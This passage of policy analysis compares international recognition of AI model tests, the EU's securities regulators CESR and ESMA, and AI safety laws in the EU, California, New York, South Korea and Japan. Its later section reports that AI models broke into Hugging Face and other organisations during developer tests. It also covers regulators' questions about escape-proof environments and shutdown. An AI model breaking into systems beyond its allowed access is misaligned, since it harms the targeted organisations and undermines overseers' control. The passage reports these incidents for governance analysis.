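Governments can recognise three different things, and each requires a different kind of trust. The liqueur shows the difference.

| What a government accepts | With a liqueur | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Another country's rule | Germany admits a 17% liqueur because French law allows it | Canada allows a model's release because it satisfies British law |
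| A foreign certificate | A French body certifies that a liqueur meets Germany's 25% minimum | A British body certifies that a model meets Canadian requirements |
| A foreign test result | A French laboratory measures 17%, and Germany decides whether that is enough | A British institute measures a model's hacking ability, and Canada decides whether it is acceptable |

A government can accept another country's test results if it trusts the measurements, whereas accepting that country's rules means trusting its judgement about risk. Test results should therefore be the easiest of the three to accept for AI institutes, which have made more progress on measurement than on deciding what risk is acceptable.

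Even measurements can be hard to transfer from one country to another. In 2014, companies selling water taps told researchers working for the Commission that 17 member states required additional national tests. Some countries tested the components and others the whole tap, so one country's test didn't measure what another required. Evaluators of AI must also choose between testing a model alone and testing the whole system that people use.

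### What exists for AI

Governments have begun by comparing their frameworks. In October 2023 the United States and Singapore published a mapping between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for companies. The mapping shows which parts of the two frameworks correspond, so a company that follows one can see what more it would have to do to follow the other. But neither government agreed to accept compliance with the other's framework in place of its own, and since both frameworks are voluntary, there was no legal requirement to waive.

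Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up a way to correct problems. A national accreditation body can check the auditor, and these bodies have international arrangements for recognising one another's work, which help certificates gain acceptance abroad. But the auditor does not measure what the company's models can do, and two developers could hold the same certificate while tolerating very different levels of danger.

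Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a body outside the EU may assess high-risk AI systems for the European market if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The body would check the systems against European rules, so the EU would recognise foreign certificates without accepting any foreign rule. The article doesn't cover evaluations of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office has its own power to conduct.

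### Does any government accept another's evaluation?

No government appears to have agreed to accept another's evaluation of an advanced model in place of its own. The British and American institutes came closest in 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised joint work on tests, information sharing and staff exchanges. But CIO Dive describes the agreement as nonbinding, and sharing a result doesn't oblige the other side to act on it. Britain's agreement with Australia, announced in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*, likewise covers evaluation practice and research findings. The international network's guidance is meant to make evaluations comparable but does not call for members to accept one another's results.

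Mutual recognition also has little to replace in most countries. Rewe needed it because German law barred the sale of the liqueur, but a foreign AI test can't replace a domestic one where no law requires a government test before a model's release.

Governments do use each other's findings informally. An opinion piece from the think tank CEPA reported that the British institute was the only body outside the United States with the access to assess Claude Mythos when Anthropic held the model back as too dangerous to release. Within a week the institute published a warning about the model's hacking ability. Other governments could either take that warning seriously or do without an independent assessment from outside the United States. They relied on Britain because they had no access of their own, which does not amount to deciding that British tests were equivalent to theirs.

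The White House showed no sign of treating British tests as a substitute for American ones when it delayed Britain's access to new models in September 2026.

### What acceptance would require

Suppose Canada required a cybersecurity test before a model's release and was considering accepting a British result instead. It would first need to know that the British team had tested the same model. Bottles of the same liqueur are nearly identical, but a developer may retrain a model or change its safeguards between the test and the release. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights could show whether the model itself had changed, but it would not cover the filters, instructions and software tools around it. The developer would have to record those separately and report later changes.

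Canada would also need to know what access the British team had. Three days with a model that refuses dangerous requests is a much weaker test than three weeks with the safeguards switched off.

Elicitation, or bringing out a model's full abilities, is probably the hardest condition to meet. If the British team got the model to break into a well-defended network, Canada could accept the finding without knowing how much effort it took, as long as the break-in was genuine. If the team failed, the model might be incapable, or the testers might have missed the right approach. A foreign warning is therefore easier to accept than a foreign clearance, but the developer needs a clearance to avoid a second test.

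Canadian officials checking a clearance would want to see the tasks, prompts and transcripts, but these may be secret. TIME reports that the American and British institutes share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so a developer's contract with one institute could stop another from seeing the evidence. Canada's institute favours secrecy for weapons-related tests, so the results on the gravest dangers may be the hardest for another government to verify.

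Mutual recognition also raises the question of who answers for a mistake. If a model that Britain had cleared caused serious harm in Canada, Canadian ministers would have to explain why they hadn't tested it. They might want Britain's AI Security Institute to accept some liability, but it has little reason to. The institute considers the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning that evaluators can't yet give confident assurances that a system is safe. A government that treated the institute's test results as clearance would be relying on them for more than the institute claims.

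AI institutes do have one advantage over the officials who handle goods. They deal with only a few developers and leading models, so two institutes could come to know each other's methods well. Canada could begin with managed recognition, accepting British results on agreed tests, repeating a sample of those tests, and keeping the right to run its own. To repeat any test, it would still need access to the model, which depends on the developer and, as Britain learned in September 2026, on the government of the country where the developer is based.

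## European securities regulators: from a voluntary network to an authority

Regulators can trust each other's work more easily if they do it in a similar way. In 2001 the EU set up the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) so that national regulators of stock markets and investment firms could agree on common standards. No member had a legal duty to follow them. Most members had adopted at least some of the standards by 2011, when the EU replaced the committee with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), so the replacement does not by itself show that the voluntary standards had failed.

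### How the committee worked

CESR was one of three "level 3" committees for finance, alongside one for banking and one for insurance. EU lawmakers passed the main laws (level 1), the Commission added detailed rules (level 2), and the committees tried to get national regulators to apply both consistently. The heads of the securities regulators from each member state, Norway and Iceland sat on CESR, and the Commission attended.

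The members' own officials drafted standards in working groups. For example, Standard 1 on financial information (2003) set out principles for checking that listed companies follow international accounting rules. The officials who wrote it were also responsible for introducing it in their own countries.

A review panel then checked what each country had done. Regulators first assessed themselves, and other members reviewed them against agreed benchmarks. The procedure resembled the open method of coordination but was more exact, because the panel marked each item of a standard as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented. An item counted as implemented if the country had made it a compulsory national rule, whether or not anyone had enforced the rule.

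### Which countries adopted the standards

In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) used the panel's marks to compare 29 countries. They scored each item 1 if implemented, 0.5 if partially implemented and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores for three standards and a set of guidelines on investment funds.

By 2010 the countries fell into five groups. Britain, Cyprus, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Portugal were among the full adopters. Some countries, including Germany and France, adopted certain standards and left others. Estonia, Latvia and several more adopted most of them, but only in part. The Czech Republic and Slovenia had both shortcomings, and Austria and Iceland had adopted only the guidelines on investment funds, which were less demanding. (Hungary fitted none of the groups.)

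Domestic institutions explain little of this. Italy and Portugal adopted everything, even though many parties can block a new law there, which should make adoption slow. Adoption should be easy where national rules already resemble the standard, which fits Britain and Ireland but not Greece and Cyprus. Britain and Ireland may also have scored well without changing much, since the marks depend only on whether national rules match the standard.

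Maggetti and Gilardi then asked whether a regulator's position in the network mattered. They counted the years that each pair of regulators had spent together on the committee, its board and its groups, so three years together in one group and one year in another counted as a tie of four. By 2006, regulators with more such ties had adopted more of Standard 1. Maggetti and Gilardi think this is mainly because regulators at the centre of the network had better information and more contact with others.

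Length of EU membership could explain the result just as well. It was the clearest predictor of a central position, but the model of adoption doesn't include it. Countries that joined in 2004 had less time both to sit on the committee's groups and to adopt a standard from 2003. The model also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among the 29 countries.

Most of the laggards caught up by 2010. In Maggetti and Gilardi's estimate, a country's score rose between 2006 and 2010 by 0.70 minus 0.65 times its 2006 score. A country that started at 0 would reach 0.70, and one that started at 0.8 would reach 0.98, shrinking the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.28. This is beta-convergence, but some of it is automatic, because countries that had already adopted everything could not score higher. Most countries had adopted the standard by 2010, and those at the centre of the network differed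 from those at its edge more in how fast they adopted it than in how much.

Maggetti and Gilardi chose CESR partly because it was among the most formal and powerful of the European regulatory networks, so they treat its results as the most that could be expected of the others. Their later study, *Network governance and the domestic adoption of soft rules* (2014), covered four networks. Countries eventually adopted more of the rules where a network monitored its members and reported publicly on them, and they adopted rules earlier where the subject made regulators depend heavily on one another.

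The finding on monitoring contrasts with the one on impact assessment, where OECD peer reviews made no difference to adoption. This may be because CESR's panel checked specific items that a regulator had helped to write, while the OECD reviewed a country's whole regulatory system.

### What the financial crisis exposed

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Commission asked a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, how to strengthen European supervision. The group reported on 25 February 2009, according to the Commission's *European financial supervision* (2009).

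The de Larosière Group found serious failures in supervision, though it did not regard supervision as a primary cause of the crisis. The three committees had no legal power to take decisions. They could not agree on and carry out a common response on money-market funds or on short-selling (betting that a share price will fall), and they had never developed the habits needed to act quickly. They also had too few staff to do much peer review, and the group called the early arrangements for it "ineffective".

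The Icelandic banks showed why this mattered. They had opened branches in other countries, but Iceland's supervisor remained responsible for them. Host countries carried much of the risk but had no effective way to challenge the supervisor's decisions. Too often, supervisors had also been unwilling to talk frankly and early about weaknesses in the institutions they oversaw. Their powers differed too, so two countries could attach very different penalties to the same rule.

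These criticisms concern a different task from the one that Maggetti and Gilardi studied. The group was writing about all three committees, and most of its examples of failed supervision were banks. It wanted to know whether supervisors could make joint decisions in an emergency. A network might be unable to do that and still be good at getting securities regulators to adopt a standard on checking company accounts.

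The group recommended replacing the committees with three European authorities and introducing binding mediation for disputes between supervisors. National supervisors would keep most of their powers and continue the day-to-day work. When ESMA replaced CESR in 2011, it gained some binding powers, including the power to settle certain disputes between national regulators, but its guidelines remained non-binding.

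### Comply or explain

What changed for guidelines was that regulators now had to give an answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. ESMA publishes a guideline. By law, national regulators must "make every effort to comply" with it, which ESMA says they should do by building it into their supervisory practice.
2. Each regulator has two months to reply. On ESMA's *Confirmation of compliance with guidelines/recommendations*, the form for this purpose, it can state that it complies, that it intends to comply by a certain date, or that it does not intend to comply with all or part of the guideline.
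3. A regulator that refuses must give full reasons. If it doesn't reply in time, it counts as non-compliant, according to joint guidelines from the three European supervisory authorities (ESAs).
4. ESMA publishes the answers in a table, and decides case by case whether to publish the reasons.
5. If a regulator still only "intends" to comply after the guideline has taken effect, ESMA treats it as non-compliant, unless the country has begun the necessary legislation or has no firms or products of the kind concerned.

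A regulator can therefore refuse to comply without penalty, but it has to do so openly. The European Employment Strategy required less of governments, which could leave an awkward guideline unmentioned in their national plans.

ESMA's guidelines on the enforcement of financial information are a useful example, because the first version replaced CESR's Standards 1 and 2 in December 2014. In ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2025) for the current version, 23 of the 27 member states answer yes, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The other four give these answers:

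| Country | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | No | Confidentiality law and unclear responsibilities stop the regulator from properly supervising a private panel that does part of the work |
| Bulgaria | No | Too few staff and too little money to follow three of the guidelines |
| Netherlands | No | The regulator needs a civil court's involvement to use some of its powers |
| Greece | Intends to comply | Waiting for legislation or regulations; no date given |

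The reasons regulators give are more informative than their answers. The Dutch regulator follows everything except parts of two guidelines, but it is recorded as a "no", the same as Bulgaria's, which lacks the resources to do the work. A regulator can also remain at "intends to comply" for a long time. Croatia first promised to comply with the earlier version by June 2016 and then by the end of 2017, and in the meantime nobody was examining the accounts of the 152 Croatian companies covered by the rules.

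### Did regulators do what they declared?

ESMA does not guarantee the accuracy of the answers in its tables, because the regulators supply them themselves. Its peer reviews provide a check on those answers. ESMA's *Peer Review on Guidelines on Enforcement of Financial Information* (2017) examined three of the guidelines through a questionnaire and visits to seven countries.

Under Guideline 5, regulators should choose which companies' accounts to examine by combining an assessment of risk with random selection or rotation, so that every company might be chosen. The reviewers concluded that the regulators in Britain, Malta, Portugal, Romania and Sweden did not comply. None of the five is on the review's list of regulators that had admitted to not complying with it.

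Portugal had a suitable method on paper but examined only 30 per cent of the companies it selected. Malta and Romania relied too much on outside signals such as complaints and press reports. Sweden did not consider how much harm an error could do to markets. Britain concentrated on its 350 largest listed companies and paid little attention to the other 1,900 or so. Random selection produced only 34 British examinations in two years. Even if all 34 were of smaller companies, each of those companies would be picked at random about once in 112 years on average (1,900 ÷ 17). Counting other routes to selection, such as complaints, the reviewers estimated that a smaller company had a 2.5 to 4 per cent chance of being examined each year.

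Guideline 2 requires sufficient staff and money. Of the 27 EU members in the review, 23 had declared that they complied. The reviewers doubted whether eight of these (Britain, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Malta, Portugal, Romania and Sweden) devoted enough staff time to the work. They did not declare any of the eight in breach, because "sufficient" is hard to define. Malta had the equivalent of less than half a full-time employee on this work, and paid an outside firm to compare accounts with a checklist.

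ESMA chose these guidelines because it expected practice to vary more on them than on others, so their results overstate the overall gap between declarations and practice. ESMA (2017) reported on a different set of guidelines, on how regulators supervise investment firms' compliance departments, and found a high level of compliance in most countries. The peer reviews may also have improved practice. PwC's *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the peer review* reports that most of the seven regulators ESMA checked again had made progress, though some were still short of staff.

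Germany is a harder case because the 2017 reviewers had recommended its method of selecting companies as an example to others, though they noted that its risk assessment could be better. In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how the German regulator, BaFin, and the private panel that carried out most examinations had handled the company.

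The reviewers found that the selection method matched Guideline 5 and that officials had followed it. But the panel did not treat press allegations against Wirecard as a sign of risk, and it never selected the company's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 while the warnings continued. It examined the 2014 accounts with too little scepticism. The reviewers also worried about BaFin's independence, because it reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before taking action. Germany had told ESMA that it could not comply with two guidelines, on enforcement powers and on publishing decisions, but its most serious failures with Wirecard came under guidelines it had said it followed.

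One scandal can't show how often this happens, and ESMA examined the case only because Wirecard had collapsed. The reviewers challenged one another's judgements to guard against hindsight. But the case shows the limits of a content test like the one Radaelli described for impact assessment. A reviewer could read the German selection method and approve it, as ESMA's reviewers did in 2017, without learning whether officials would recognise a fraud.

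### Did the network prepare the ground?

Maggetti and Gilardi argue that the creation of ESMA was more an expansion of EU authority, for which the crisis provided an opportunity, than an admission of failure. There is good evidence of continuity between CESR and ESMA. ESMA turned CESR's standards into its own guidelines and kept the meetings, begun in 2005, at which national officials compare difficult accounting cases. In 2017 ESMA's reviewers recommended these meetings as a model for other fields. The de Larosière Group also credited the three committees with contributing significantly to financial integration and proposed building the new authorities from them.

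The Level 3 Committees, whose officials had spent years writing voluntary standards together, themselves wanted stronger rules. They told the de Larosière Group that their advisory role would severely limit any further progress. In their April 2009 reply to the Group's report, they supported a broad core of harmonised European rules and fewer national exceptions.

This makes it plausible that the network made the authority easier to create, but it is less clear that the network would have led to an authority without the crisis. The committees' request is also evidence that soft standards were not enough, because the people who knew them best thought the standards had reached their limit.

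Binding law also backed CESR's standards from the start. From 2005, listed companies in the EU had to use international accounting rules in their group accounts, and an EU directive required each country to name an authority to check those accounts. The regulators only had to agree on how to do a job the law had already given them. No such law backs the guidance of the international network of AI institutes, and the network's members don't have to explain a refusal to follow it.

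## AI safety practice written into law: Europe, the United States and East Asia

The EU has also backed its voluntary text on advanced AI with a law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. California, New York, South Korea and Japan have also passed AI laws. The US government calls its scheme voluntary, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force two models off the market.

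### How the EU code works

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act binds them either way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, says that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing does not protect a company from investigation. Only official European technical standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, and companies can use the code to show compliance until those standards exist.

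Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask a signatory to:

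- write a safety framework that states how much risk it will accept, follow it, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy
- examine each model for at least four dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation)
- go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable
- bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions
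- send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable resembles the one companies made in Seoul, and each company still sets its own limit. But the AI Office can read that limit and the reasoning behind it, and act under the law if it finds them inadequate.

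By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. More than a year later, the Commission's list of signatories did not include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

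Of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments, nine have signed at least the code's safety chapter, but none of the seven based in Asia has. Signing shows only that a company wants to use the code. The law places the same duties on any company that offers a sufficiently advanced model in Europe, whether or not it signs.

### The AI Office gets its powers

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the AI Office is supposed to use in order. It can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. Finally, it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

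The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that a company can be fined for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if its model is safe. However, the office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

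These powers seem to have had some effect before they began. The Commission spent months asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments that spring. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesman saying that once the powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Anthropic agreed to share the model in June. This looks like the shadow of hierarchy, although Anthropic was also under political pressure and may have agreed for other reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access to Mythos before the EU did, without any legal power to demand it.

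### Is the EU investigating OpenAI and Anthropic?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in a report carried by Euronext.

In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this its first regulatory move under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and demanded more, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they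 cannot escape), external evaluation, and how companies monitor their models' use.

By 6 December the EU had not formally opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported in October that it was investigating them. That day, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

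If proceedings open, the main dispute will probably be about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. But the Act also requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, and that duty would mean little if it began only at release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. No court has yet decided how the two provisions interact.

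The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. The Next Web reported that the unit using the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. The EU was adding 38 more, according to Fortune (2026). American political pressure may also discourage large fines. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

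### One duty in five places

The table compares what five governments require in place of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The EU row combines the code with the Act that underlies it.

| Place | Which developers | What they must do | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m | Enforceable since August 2026 |
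| California (SB 53) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500m | Publish a framework, follow it and justify changes | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Close to California's definition | Publish a framework and follow it | $1m; $3m for repeat violations | Starts in January 2027 |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Manage risks and report to the ministry; no duty to publish a framework | 30m won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year |
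| Japan (AI Promotion Act) | No threshold | Cooperate with government policy; no framework | None | Fully in force since September 2025 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU rule but not under the Californian or Korean one. The fines differ far more. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in Korea, where a breach of the safety duties leads to a fine only if the company ignores an order to correct it. (Sources differ on New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while the governor's office announced $3 million for repeat violations.)

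Of the five jurisdictions, only California and New York require developers to publish their frameworks outright. Mistral could meet its European duty with a confidential document, and may already be doing so. Before SB 53, none of the five required publication, so all 10 pairs of jurisdictions matched on this point. If the EU's conditional rule counts as not requiring publication, 4 of the 10 pairs match now, so the laws have become less alike even as the practice has spread.

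### What the laws took from voluntary commitments

California's SB 53 made an existing practice compulsory. Its main duty is to publish a safety framework, which the law's findings describe as a best practice that major developers had already established voluntarily. The findings add that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. The law also adopts the smaller promise from Seoul to explain changes to a framework, and requires large developers to publish their justification for any material change within 30 days. If xAI removed its thresholds without a clear explanation now, as it did in August 2025, it could be fined.

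Incident reporting has a weaker link to soft law. The Hiroshima code asks developers to work towards sharing and reporting incidents but sets no deadline. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from a binding measure, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government when they trained models above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York kept the number. South Korea also uses it, though it could have chosen the figure independently.

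The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high has been adopted less widely. The EU code contains a version of it, but California's SB 53 does not. SB 53 requires a large developer to say how it decides whether to release a model, and then to do what it said. But the developer can lower its standards and comply with the lower ones. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a month after SB 53 took effect, the law required it to explain the change but not to keep the promise.

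A duty to follow one's own framework could even encourage companies to promise less, because a precise framework is easier to break than a vague one, and breaking it now carries legal risk under SB 53. It is too early to tell whether developers are responding this way, because they had begun to loosen their frameworks before the law existed.

California's law covers large developers' internal use of their own models, which may fall outside the AI Act. They must assess catastrophic risks from this use and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments, so the law can apply before a model is on sale.

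### New York moves closer to California

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. The bill prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

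Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought most of the text into line with California's law. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and, according to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million.

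This comes close to emulation on Bulmer and Padgett's scale, and no higher authority ordered it. But the two states belong to one country, and pressure from the federal government gave them a reason to agree. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump had issued an order intended to discourage state AI laws, in which he complained of "50 discordant" sets of rules. Having nearly the same law in two large states weakens that complaint, which probably helped the case for alignment, although Hochul's stated objections concerned the bill itself, and technology companies had lobbied against it.

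The two states converged mostly on California's weaker law. New York gave up its ban and most of its fines, while California changed nothing. New York did keep some stricter rules, including the shorter deadline for incident reports and a new office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and write further rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also notes that developers have to disclose who owns them.

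Congress could still override both laws. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Washington's voluntary framework and export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns about American competitiveness and then shortened the period.

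The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also gave officials until August to define "covered frontier model", the term that determines which models it applies to. The paper warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

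Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. The department withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and the company restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

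On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had asked it to do so. In July the administration approved a broad launch. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary licensing system.

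The website Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory licensing scheme that Congress had not authorized. Congress has not authorized the June order, but it has authorized export controls. The government can thus ask for cooperation under the order and, if a company refuses, threaten action under export law. This threat is limited because officials have to justify each use of the controls on grounds of national security. It has led to only one forced withdrawal so far, though OpenAI's caution suggests that one may be enough to influence other companies.

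The Trump administration finished its framework for AI model release in early August and has not published it. Under the shadow of hierarchy in Europe, by contrast, companies that prefer soft law can at least read a draft of the directive that might replace it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about the US framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists unknowns that include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Other governments can hardly copy a secret rule, and an AI institute abroad cannot find out whether it will be the next to get access to a model or will be excluded.

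### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

In September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led a call for stronger controls on the most advanced models. Leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed it. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, reports that the signatories advocate mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also propose exploring a new international institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

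The call is for binding duties, but it does not create any. Komaitis supports the testing but doubts the need for a central institution, preferring to build expertise in many countries and connect it through common standards. The international network of AI institutes already works somewhat like this, though without the guaranteed access to models that mandatory testing would bring.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. Nine governments signed it (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone), along with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. Only four of the international network's ten members signed.

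Its strongest sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The AI Act gives this commitment some force in France. Britain has no such standards for developers, so the commitment has little effect there until Parliament passes a law. Developers make a more cautious promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves an institute's access roughly unchanged.

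The declaration goes further than the Seoul commitments on two points. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. If they do, researchers will for the first time be able to compare several countries' results without reconstructing the methods. However, the declaration gives no date for publication and names nobody to check that it happens.

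Britain's plan is the least developed. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The compact would be another voluntary text, and waiting for it could delay binding legislation.

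### Soft law, incidents or politics?

The voluntary commitments cannot have caused the EU's law, because negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before companies made their promises in Seoul. The law may even have encouraged the commitments, since companies that knew it was coming had a reason to show that they could regulate themselves. But soft law did supply the content. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks but gives little detail on how, and the drafters of the code could use frameworks that companies had already written.

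Domestic politics led California to pass an AI safety law, but much of the law's content came from soft law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing unreasonably dangerous ones. SB 53, which passed a year later, required something leading companies were already doing. Anthropic endorsed the bill and had an obvious interest in doing so, because it would require competitors to do something Anthropic already did. Voluntary practice made a law easier to pass, but it also let legislators settle for a modest standard.

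The evidence for East Asia is more limited. South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit, but the law does not require the published frameworks that were the summit's main result. Japan led the G7 when it agreed the Hiroshima code, and its own law keeps the code's voluntary approach. The government can investigate harm and give advice, but it cannot fine anyone. In both countries, soft law seems to have been more an alternative to binding rules than a first step towards them.

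The break-ins of summer 2026 came too late to explain any of these laws. Even the EU's enforcement date was set in 2024. The break-ins affected what the AI Office investigated first, and they probably explain why the Paris Declaration mentions shutdown during training and "AI control incidents". They also gave critics of voluntary reporting a new argument. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones. Europe's securities regulators had said much the same about their own standards in 2009.

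The American order is the clearest case of a response to events. Mondaq, which publishes analysis by law firms, says the order was prompted by new models, including Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Soft law had provided some preparation, since the American AI institute already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But those agreements had existed for almost two years before the administration asked every leading developer for the same access, which it did within two months of the announcement of Mythos. Domestic politics then cut the review period by two-thirds.

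## What separates the cases that converged from those that did not

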